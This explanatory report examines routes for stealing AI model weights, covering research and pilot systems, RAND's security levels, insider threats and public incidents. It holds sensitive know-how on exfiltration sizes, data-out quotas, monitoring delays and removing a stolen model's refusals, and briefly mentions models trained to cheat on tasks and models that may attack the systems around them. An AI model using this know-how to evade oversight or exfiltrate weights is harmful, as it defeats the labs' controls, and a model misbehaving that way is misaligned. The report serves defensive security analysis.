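# Research and Pilot Systems as Routes for the Theft of AI Model Weights

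## Model weights and where they sit inside an AI lab

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer chooses the model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, and then runs a training program that adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model performs well. Whoever copies those numbers can run the model without its developer. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) ranks unreleased weights above everything else the company had to protect on its research systems.

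Labs keep model weights on research and pilot systems as well as on the servers that handle customer requests. Researchers use the research systems to train, modify and test models. Pilots are limited trials of a model with staff or selected outsiders before general release. Specialists disagree about whether weights and sensitive data are most likely to leave a lab through research and pilot systems.

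Model weights are attractive to thieves mostly because training a model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) to run a model of that generation. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

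A lab cannot recall a stolen copy. It can close a customer's account because every request passes through its own machines, but it cannot control a copy on someone else's. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, said in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that the lab can no longer monitor what a stolen model does and that the thief can remove its trained-in refusals with further training. Nevo also thinks releasing a better model does not undo the harm if the stolen one is already capable of something terrible. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

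### The size of a checkpoint

Engineers save copies of the weights during and after training. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and for the weights alone its size is a simple product:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one learned number, and labs commonly store each in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters therefore takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports tests on a larger internal model with 2 trillion parameters, whose weights would take up 4 terabytes at the same precision.

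Resuming an interrupted training run requires much more data than the weights alone. The training program keeps running averages for every parameter, which it uses to decide how far to move each one, and engineers have to save those too. *TierCheck* (2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weights and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. The software in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) saves only the 12 bytes because it rebuilds the 16-bit copy after loading. For the paper's example of 166.7 billion parameters, that comes to 1,863 gibibytes (about 2 terabytes), as much as the 16-bit weights of a model six times larger.

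*FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a training run in which engineers saved two kinds of files, 923 gigabytes for resuming training and about 225 gigabytes of weights for serving and evaluation. A thief who only wants to run the model needs only the smaller files. The engineers exported these while training was still going on, so usable copies existed well before the model was finished.

Saved weights are also easier to move than weights in use. During training, many processors may each hold a slice of the model. A checkpoint brings the slices together, and the Olmo-core format lets the next run load them onto a different arrangement of machines. However, RAND considers the weights' size an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short design document.

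### From training to customers

Some machine must hold the weights at every stage of a model's life, since the model cannot run without them. But according to RAND, most uses do not require free access to read the full weights, and a lab can place an interface that resists copying between the weights and the people working on the model.

Engineers can train a model without taking a copy of its weights elsewhere. The processors update the weights at every step, while the engineers need to start the run, watch it, and restart it from a checkpoint when something breaks. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that adapts a model to some purpose, changes the weights again and produces new checkpoints. It doesn't require giving anyone a copy either. Labs offer fine-tuning to customers, who supply examples and never see the resulting file.

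Interpretability research is harder to do without direct access to the weights, because it tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. These include the weights and the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists interpretability with training, fine-tuning and inference (running a trained model) as work whose systems need direct access to the weights. The draft standard would confine these systems to isolated parts of the network, called weight enclaves, and would run experiments conducted by AI models outside the enclaves.

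Most evaluators only need to query the model, since they send it a task and score its response. A machine behind the interface still holds a full copy of the weights.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, in which testers send queries and see none of the model's internals, as typical of current third-party evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out two deeper levels. Grey-box access gives testers a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to each word. White-box access gives them all the activations and gradients. Gradients are values that indicate which way to adjust each weight during training.

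Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and hidden backdoors, which is a reason to give testers deeper access to a model. Deeper access also carries a security risk, since even grey-box testers may learn details of the architecture. But a lab can let testers study the model's internals on the lab's own machines, so deeper testing does not require a copy of the weights at another site.

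After a model is released, its weights sit on production servers and customers query it through an application programming interface (API). The exception is on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model and the weights leave the lab's systems. Some models are never released, so securing production systems does not protect their weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal research model, comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not intend to release.

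### Types of environment

RAND considered five settings in which a lab has to protect a model: training, research on trained large models, internal use, the public API and on-premises deployment. A slightly different division, by each system's purpose and whether it needs the weights at all, is more useful for examining research and pilot systems.

A research cluster is a group of connected computers on which staff train, modify and test models that are not serving customers. It needs the models' weights and tends to hold other sensitive material too. In 2024 OpenAI listed unreleased models, algorithmic secrets and credentials among the assets in its research environment. It said the environment is hard to secure because experiments vary and change quickly, and because researchers sometimes need exceptions to security rules, which the security team must offset with other controls. In *Pacing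 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was adding stronger isolation to the environments where it trains and evaluates its frontier models, and removing shared services that might be vulnerable.

An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computing environment that runs a model's actions during a test. OpenAI uses virtual computers in the cloud for this, and gives editing a PowerPoint file as an example of such an action. The sandbox itself needs no weights, because the model can run on other machines and send only its commands to the sandbox. An escape from a sandbox therefore becomes a theft of weights only if there is a path from the sandbox to the storage that holds the weights and a person or program copies them out.

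Vendor environments are the systems that a lab's contractors use to access its models or data. Much of this work, such as writing test questions or grading answers, only requires querying a model. In those cases, the amount that can be stolen from a contractor depends on what else the lab has shared with it. RAND lists vendors with access to information among the routes for a supply-chain attack.

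Production systems serve customers. They need the weights and must stay online, which limits how far a lab can isolate them. But their work is far more uniform than research, so a lab has a better chance of specifying in advance what each program may access.

These boundaries protect the weights only as long as all copies stay inside them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) observed that some weights still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to scale this back. RAND treats additional, less secure copies as a separate attack route. A lab may guard its main store well and still lose the model through a copy someone made for convenience.

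### What a lab can lose

News of a "leak" at an AI company can refer to five quite different losses, and the remedies differ as much as the damage.

A thief who takes the weights, as described above, has the whole model permanently. Unauthorized use of the model is less serious. An intruder with a stolen account, or an outsider who finds a way into an early trial, can send queries to the model, but the lab can watch those queries and cut them off. Over time, however, unauthorized use can come close to theft of the model. RAND's list of attacks includes model extraction, which reconstructs a model through its interface, and distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first.

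Secrets are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system. A lab can cancel a stolen key and issue a new one, so the harm depends on what the thief accessed before the lab cancelled it. A lab cannot replace stolen data in this way. Data includes customers' records, internal documents, private test questions and training material, although labs often scrape training material from public sources or buy it from firms that also sell it to others.

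Know-how is the hardest to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of know-how with the theft of weights. A stolen weight file gives the thief a working model at once, whereas a thief who takes a training method needs computing power, data and engineers to use it, but can then apply it to one generation of models after another. A method may also be simple enough to pass on in conversation.

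One loss can lead to another. For example, a stolen key can open the storage that holds the weights, and stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. But evidence of one loss is not evidence of another. A breach that exposed credentials in a research cluster shows something about how well the lab guarded the cluster, but it does not show whether any weights were taken.

### RAND's common vocabulary

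Labs and policymakers take much of their language for discussing these risks from the 2024 RAND report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. These range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them, though mostly against targets other than AI labs.

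RAND then defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level is meant to withstand the class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Approximate scale of the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 likely stops amateur attempts |
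| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most moderate-effort or untargeted attacks |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 likely stops syndicates and insiders |
| OC4, leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 likely stops most of their standard operations |
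| OC5, the most capable states at full effort | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it and applies to a lab's defences as a whole. SL2, for example, requires a lab to keep weights only on servers, so a lab with a copy on a researcher's laptop would not meet it. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5; the task force behind the SL5 draft hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, who helps lead that task force, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were between finishing SL2 and settling into SL3. That was an informal estimate, since labs do not publish their levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a parallel scale for know-how, because a lab may want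 to protect its methods and its weights to different standards.

RAND's experts scored each attack vector by the class of attacker able to carry it out, but they did not rank the parts of a lab against one another. There are three views about where the weak point lies. One is that it lies in the research and pilot systems, which hold real weights under controls that must keep being adapted for new experiments. Another is that it lies with the people who have legitimate access, whichever system they use. The third is that data centres, suppliers and know-how matter more, because the most capable attackers can get in through buildings and equipment, and because much of what a rival wants is what researchers know.

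## The case that research and pilot systems are the weakest point

The closest published statement of this view is an essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The essay argues that AI companies' security does not match the capabilities of the models they use internally. It recommends strengthening security around those models first because the most capable models are probably internal, some internal models lack safety guardrails, some can reach training systems, and outsiders rarely examine them. It rates the leading companies at roughly SL3 and recommends that they protect their riskier internal models against attackers of class OC4 or above.

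This argument is mainly about where a theft would do the most harm. The claim that weights are also most likely to be stolen through research systems depends on how researchers work. OpenAI supplied part of the case for that claim in 2024, when it described research infrastructure as hard to secure, but it did not call research its weakest point. RAND and two 2026 studies of how labs use AI internally supply other parts, but they do not rank research systems as the most likely route either.

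### Copies, users and code

Research produces many copies of a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds that a lab should keep track of. Helpful-only models are versions without built-in safeguards, which labs use in safety tests. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave, for example by cheating on tasks, in order to study the behaviour. Labs also train some models on material such as biological data to find out how dangerous they could become. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) adds that internal models often change through short-lived variants, while public models come out as separate releases.

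Labs do not always know where these copies are. RAND's description of SL2 allows for untracked copies on a lab's internal network, because researchers may copy weights to another server to work with them. It calls for the lab either to prevent copies that break its rules or to search for them regularly. If weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, as Thiergart said in 2025, a search of the servers would miss those copies. Thiergart named no lab and gave no figures, so it is unclear how common this was.

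Researchers also need broader access than customers do. According to RAND, popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives users full access to the weights. Anyone with that access can copy them. AI agents increasingly have such access too. Delaney and colleagues write that internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, private code and model weights. They expect agents that automate AI research to need even more access. An intruder who takes over a researcher's account or agent gets the same access.

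Research code changes quickly, which makes it hard to check. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic lab that uses AI agents to write code. It questions whether people have enough time to review so many changes. It also notes that reviewers judge each change separately, so a series of acceptable changes can gradually weaken security. The paper reconstructs this lab from public documents and does not measure what happens at any real one.

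The public evidence does not support the stronger claim, made in some versions of the argument, that research code in general runs without any review. Carlucci and colleagues assumed that a person ordinarily reviews agent-written code before it is added to the codebase. OpenAI said in 2024 that more than one person had to approve changes to the code that sets up its research infrastructure. It did not describe a similar approval for the experiments researchers run on that infrastructure, although it did limit what those experiments could do.

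### Shared services, disabled safeguards and monitoring

Experiments on a cluster often share software repositories, caches and log-in systems, and need credentials to access them. One flaw in a shared system, or one stolen credential, can therefore expose many experiments at once. To limit this risk, RAND recommends at SL3 that weights, and the encryption keys that protect them, be kept on machines that do not also run less secure applications.

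Labs also switch off safeguards on purpose, because evaluators testing for a model's most dangerous abilities need it to attempt dangerous tasks instead of refusing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training either. Stealing a helpful-only version saves a thief only some work, since anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals. Missing safeguards matter more when the model itself may attack the systems around it. In the July 2026 breach, OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for hacking tests, many experiments had shared one credential, and staff had let an earlier run continue after an alert.

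Monitoring is easier when normal activity is predictable. A transfer of several terabytes would stand out on a system that answers customers' questions, but programs on a research cluster routinely save and load checkpoints of that size. RAND recommends automatic alerts for unusual volumes and patterns of traffic, but these are harder to set without constant false alarms when legitimate work is more varied.

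Monitoring may also be too slow. Carlucci and colleagues questioned whether a 30-minute delay is quick enough for AI agents. Copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint in 30 minutes requires a connection of about 9 gigabits per second. Transfers at that speed are normal between machines in a modern data centre, but a lab could notice or block one on a connection to the outside. Watching the cluster's outer boundary may therefore work better than looking for suspicious copies inside it. Outsiders cannot tell how well labs do this, and OpenAI withheld details of its detection methods.

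Temporary arrangements can outlast their purpose. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published frameworks identify someone who can temporarily expand a model's deployment before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it again. Such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. Under OpenAI's system, staff access to sensitive resources expires after a limited period unless they renew it. This deals with forgotten permissions, but a forgotten copy of the weights can remain on a server after everyone's access to the main store has expired.

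### RAND's advice on copies and access

RAND recommends that labs centralise copies of the weights, give fewer people access, and harden the interfaces through which people use the weights, each of which changes how researchers can work.

At SL2, a lab keeps all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls. RAND considers this a precondition for many other protections, since a lab cannot guard a copy it does not know about. At SL3, the lab stores weights in a few centrally managed places. Training, research and production may each have a copy, but any further copy of the full weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Researchers therefore have to run their experiments where the weights are stored, instead of moving a checkpoint to whatever machine is free.

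RAND's SL3 benchmark also limits how many people have each kind of access:

| Type of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND held that better interfaces can ease much of the conflict, because people who cannot copy the weights pose less risk, even if there are many of them.

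It describes three kinds of interface. One offers only functions that the security team has checked. For fine-tuning, a researcher could use one function that runs the model and returns its final layer's output, and another that passes gradients back through the model. The researcher can train the model this way without reading its weights. The security team has to check what happens when someone uses a function thousands of times, because a function that reveals a tiny part of the weights each time could eventually reveal all of them. An unusual experiment may have to wait until the team has checked a new function.

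Another kind lets researchers run any code they like in a secure environment, but limits how much data can leave it. RAND gives two examples of such a limit. One caps the total output at less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which is 20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model. The other gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 or so accounts. If all 50 used their full quota, the total would be:

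50 accounts × 1 gigabyte × 12 months = 600 gigabytes per year

That is 30 times the 1 percent cap, so the individual quotas do not enforce the cap by themselves. A thief may also need less than the full file. RAND advises labs to assume that a version with only 4 bits per weight would still perform well, which reduces 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need more than 40 years to take that much out, but an intruder controlling all 50 accounts would need ten months. A lab therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each person. RAND also recommends a large safety margin, because part of a model may be useful and thieves may find better ways to compress it. Some of its experts called output limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

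The last kind is an isolated network in a controlled room. Researchers can use any code and see any output, but they cannot bring in storage devices or connect to anything outside. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible research, including work with tools that need the full weights, but it is more expensive and harder to extend to many people.

These measures protect know-how less well because, as RAND's later study notes, a lab cannot gather it on a few secure servers.

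### Public cases of exposed systems

In the best-documented exposure of research data, Microsoft's AI researchers left 38 terabytes open to the public while sharing image-recognition models and training data. They had posted a download link on the code-sharing site GitHub that should have opened only the files they meant to share. Instead, it opened the whole storage account and let visitors change or delete files. The researchers first posted such a link in July 2020. It was due to expire in 2021, but Microsoft staff extended it to 2051. The security company Wiz found the exposure in June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the link two days after Wiz reported it. The two companies disclosed the exposure that September.

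The storage account had been open for nearly three years. It held backups of two employees' computers, including passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. It also held model files, but the researchers were giving those models away. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed, and neither company reported the loss of any secret model's weights. The more serious danger was that somebody could have used the passwords and keys to get into other systems, or tampered with models that other people were downloading.

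Attackers have broken into computing clusters that run Ray, open-source software that spreads AI computations across many machines. Its developer, Anyscale, intended Ray for use inside a protected network, and by default it did not require a login. Some organisations nevertheless made their Ray clusters reachable from the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that the break-ins had been going on since at least September 2023. The attackers used the clusters' processors to mine cryptocurrency and gained access to database passwords, cloud accounts and keys for other services. Oligo warned that they could also steal or alter models on the clusters, but it did not identify a developer whose weights they had taken.

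In November 2025, Oligo described a second wave of attacks after the warning, in which the attackers' software spread from one Ray cluster to another. By then the company counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet. Not all of these were research systems, because Ray also runs finished services.

An intruder did take weights from NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and images. According to the company, someone broke into its GitHub account and other repositories on October 6, 2022. The source code and weights of its image model soon began circulating on file-sharing networks. The company did not publish full details of how the intruder got in or how long the access lasted. NovelAI had released the image generator to customers only days before, so the stolen model was not an unreleased experiment. But the intruder took the weights from the systems where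 the company kept its code, not through the service its customers used.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Taken literally, this conflicts with the NovelAI case. Perhaps the report does not count that theft because NovelAI had built its image model on Stable Diffusion, whose developers had already released its weights, so the stolen model was a modified version of an open one. The finding is easier to defend if it refers only to the closed models of leading developers.

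More recent incidents at leading developers have mostly exposed things other than model weights. In 2025 an employee of xAI, the developer of Grok, published a key on GitHub that gave access to dozens of private models, some of them unreleased. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key still worked almost two months after the security company GitGuardian had warned the employee. Anyone who found the key could send queries to the models but could not download their weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds three incidents at Anthropic in March and April 2026. A badly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, and outsiders were able to use Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

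### Whether an intruder could reach the weights

These cases show that researchers and developers leave systems open, sometimes for years, but they are weaker evidence that weights are usually stolen this way. An intruder on a research system can steal weights only if the system holds them or a secret that gives access to them. The intruder also needs a way to send out a very large file. NovelAI's repositories met these conditions. The Microsoft storage account contained secrets, but nobody has shown that they led to unreleased weights. The xAI key only let an outsider use the models.

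A lab can break this chain even when it cannot secure every experiment. OpenAI, for example, said in 2024 that it connected the storage for weights to its research environment through private links, required several people to approve access, and blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. An intruder who took over one experiment on such a cluster would still need permission to read the weights and a route to send them out. OpenAI has not said publicly how much protection remained when it allowed exceptions to its rules.

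Delaney and colleagues think an outsider would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. They give no detailed reasons, but one is fairly clear. When a lab releases a model, it adds the weights to production servers and usually keeps them on research systems too, so a thief has more places to try.

A narrower version of the view that research systems are the weakest point applies only to unreleased models. Almost any theft of an unreleased model's weights has to involve the research and pilot systems, however well the lab guards them, because there is nowhere else to take the weights from. For released models, the claim requires a comparison with production systems, and too few thefts are publicly known to make one. Even for unreleased models, the location of the weights does not show whether the thief would be an outsider, who would have to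 break into the cluster, or one of the lab's staff who already have permission to read them.

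## The case that people with legitimate access are the weakest point

A second view is that who has access to the weights matters more than where they are stored. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a lab's systems, including employees, contractors and departing staff. Passwords, encryption and network isolation keep out people who lack permission, but they have to let in a researcher whose job involves reading the weights. If that researcher decides to steal the model, it may matter little whether the copy is on a research cluster or a production server.

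Delaney and colleagues treat insiders and misbehaviour by the models themselves as the two main threats from models in internal use. They warn that an employee or contractor could steal a model, misuse it or secretly alter it, possibly with help from a foreign government or a criminal group. They think AI worsens the familiar problem of disloyal employees, because the model is both worth stealing and a powerful tool for doing other damage. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, covered the arrest of an OpenAI engineer that October. They reported that researchers thought the case showed AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

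An insider has advantages over an intruder, who must find the weights, obtain a credential and avoid looking out of place. A researcher may already have the credential and know where the checkpoints are, and security staff expect to see that researcher opening them. These advantages do not help against limits on how much data can leave a system. RAND's example of a 1-gigabyte monthly quota would slow a dishonest researcher as much as it would slow a hacker using that researcher's account.

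Outsiders can also become insiders by getting hired. In a filing before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. The filing also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure staff after they join, as Constantin reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

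Some insiders cause losses by mistake. The Microsoft researchers who posted an overly broad link and the xAI employee who published a key all had legitimate access, and nobody has accused them of acting on purpose. The disagreement between the first two views is therefore partly about whether to classify the same events as failures of research security, because of the system involved, or as insider incidents, because of the person involved.

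### Evidence from ordinary firms

The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University has the best-known collection of insider cases, which it began gathering in 2001. The cases come from many industries and include fraud and sabotage as well as theft of intellectual property. In 2011 CERT's researchers reported that many people who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving their employer. They recommended monitoring employees more closely around their departure.

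That finding covers only people who were caught. Employers often examine an employee's computer and accounts after a resignation, so they are more likely to discover copying that happened shortly before it. An insider who stays in the job and copies material slowly is less likely to be discovered. Companies also settle some cases privately, and a database built from court records and press reports will miss those. Insiders therefore probably steal just before leaving less often than the known cases suggest, though the size of the difference is unknown.

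Large surveys of breaches have a different limitation. Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, for example, counts a breach as internal whether an employee sold a file or sent it to the wrong person by mistake. A high figure for insiders may therefore reflect carelessness more than betrayal.

These findings probably apply better to an AI lab's know-how than to its weights. Engineers move between competing AI companies as they do elsewhere in the technology industry, and some may take documents with them. Stealing weights has no close parallel in ordinary firms, because the file is far larger than a set of designs and few employees need to copy it. A state that wanted the weights might also recruit someone and wait for years, so there would be no burst of copying before a resignation.

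### Three cases at AI companies

Three public cases involve engineers at leading AI companies. The accusations concern documents, files and conversations, and none is known to include model weights.

| Case | Legal position | Material | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Convicted of stealing trade secrets; appealing | Documents about chips and data-centre software | Google's internal network |
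| Xuechen Li, xAI | Accused in a civil suit | Confidential files, reportedly the code base | A company laptop |
| An engineer at OpenAI | Charged; presumed innocent | Private conversations | An executive conference room |

Only the Google case is known to have gone to trial. Ding, a software engineer, joined the company in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a type of network card. During those months he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and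 modifying Google's technology.

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets. As Bloomberg Law reported in *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), they accused Google and the prosecutors of turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law. In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

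In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

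Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still continued for about eleven months. Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which fits CERT's finding about departures. But he had started copying about a year and a half earlier, and the documents had already left Google's internal network by the time of the download, so a check on his last month at work would have come too late to prevent that.

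Copying a model's weights would have been harder to hide. Even if each page took up 1 megabyte, which is a generous estimate, 2,000 pages would total 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of a 2-terabyte checkpoint. The case is good evidence that an insider can steal know-how over a long period, but weaker evidence that the same person could have taken weights.

The accusations against Li come from his former employer, xAI, and remain allegations. He joined in February 2024 as one of the company's first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on July 25, 2025, he copied confidential material from his company laptop to storage he controlled. On the same day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says that Li, with his lawyer present,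 admitted the copying in a handwritten document and in meetings, and also admitted trying to hide it.

The complaint lists model weights among the secrets that xAI protects, but not among the things Li allegedly took. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the "entire code base". Li's job gave him access to parts from across xAI's technology stack, so he may have been able to reach much more than was on the laptop.

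At a hearing in September 2025, Li's lawyer accepted that the court would issue a temporary restraining order. His objection, which did not address the accusation itself, was that parts of the order might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

xAI also sued OpenAI for stealing its secrets. A federal judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* adds that the judge considered OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects a routine part of hiring. She did not want employers to risk a lawsuit whenever they asked about a candidate's earlier work. Her ruling on OpenAI's conduct does not settle whether Li copied the files.

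xAI had taken a number of precautions. According to the complaint, it checked employees' backgrounds, trained them to handle sensitive data, encrypted their devices and required them to return all confidential material when they left. Li signed a certificate to that effect on August 1, a week after the alleged copying. Such a certificate helps a company in court, but it cannot stop someone who is willing to sign it falsely. Encryption protects a laptop from a stranger who steals it and does nothing against the employee who knows the password.

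In the OpenAI case, the alleged target was a meeting room. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room on about September 30, 2026, about two days after someone installed it. Security footage showed an engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They said meetings in the room often dealt with confidential research, product plans and the company's relations with government.

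The complaint also alleges that he returned to the room on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television. OpenAI's security staff allegedly found a similar recorder that day in a bag with his wallet and identification (Kanchwala, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, 2026). A court has since ordered him to stay in custody (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). The defence asked the public to withhold judgment (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device*, 2026).

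If the allegations are true, the engineer's main advantage was being able to walk around the building. He also allegedly used internal tools to look up meeting rooms, calendars and executives' travel. A recorder can capture a research method explained in a meeting, though not weights, and restricting access to the research cluster would not have prevented that.

### Warnings from OpenAI staff

The discovery of the recorder did not surprise a number of former OpenAI employees, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Five unnamed people told Reuters that some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that employees had taken such concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors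 than about security.

Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

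OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only part of its code and no model weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive research documents. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

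The two sides therefore dispute how lax OpenAI's controls were, and the criticism rests on anonymous sources. But their accounts conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI could have kept the weights in a separate, well-guarded store while letting many employees read about one another's research. An ordinary employee would then have found it much easier to take know-how than to take model weights.

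### How systems determine the number of insiders

The views about systems and people are largely compatible, because an insider can steal weights only if a system gives them access. Delaney and colleagues divide insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. Vetting and records of past security violations are evidence about motive. Opportunity depends on the lab's systems, and Delaney and colleagues want labs to tell regulators how many people have each level of access.

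A simple calculation illustrates why that number matters. Suppose that each person who can copy the weights has the same probability *p* of trying to steal them in a given year, independently of everyone else. If *n* people can copy them, the probability that at least one tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

No public study has measured how likely a person with access at an AI lab is to steal the weights in a given year, so the figure of 1 in 1,000 used here is only an example. With 20 people, the most that RAND's SL3 benchmark allows to make copies, the probability that at least one of them steals the weights is about 2 percent a year. With 1,000 people it is about 63 percent. If better vetting halved each person's likelihood of stealing, the figure for 1,000 people would still be about 39 percent. Vetting would have to make each person about 50 times less likely to steal to match the effect of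 cutting access from 1,000 people to 20.

The calculation may understate the risk from small groups. A foreign intelligence service that knows only 20 people can copy the weights will concentrate on those 20, so *p* may rise as *n* falls. A lab that restricts access therefore still has reason to vet the people who keep it, and can vet them more thoroughly because there are fewer of them. It can also require a second person to approve each copy, so that one dishonest employee cannot copy the weights alone.

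A count of potential insider thieves has to include everyone with access, whatever their job title. That includes contractors, since outsiders used Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. It also includes the administrators of the systems that store the weights, who may never run an experiment. If hundreds of people can read checkpoints on a research cluster, all of them count. The interfaces that RAND recommends would reduce that number without removing anyone from the research.

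### Vetting and monitoring staff

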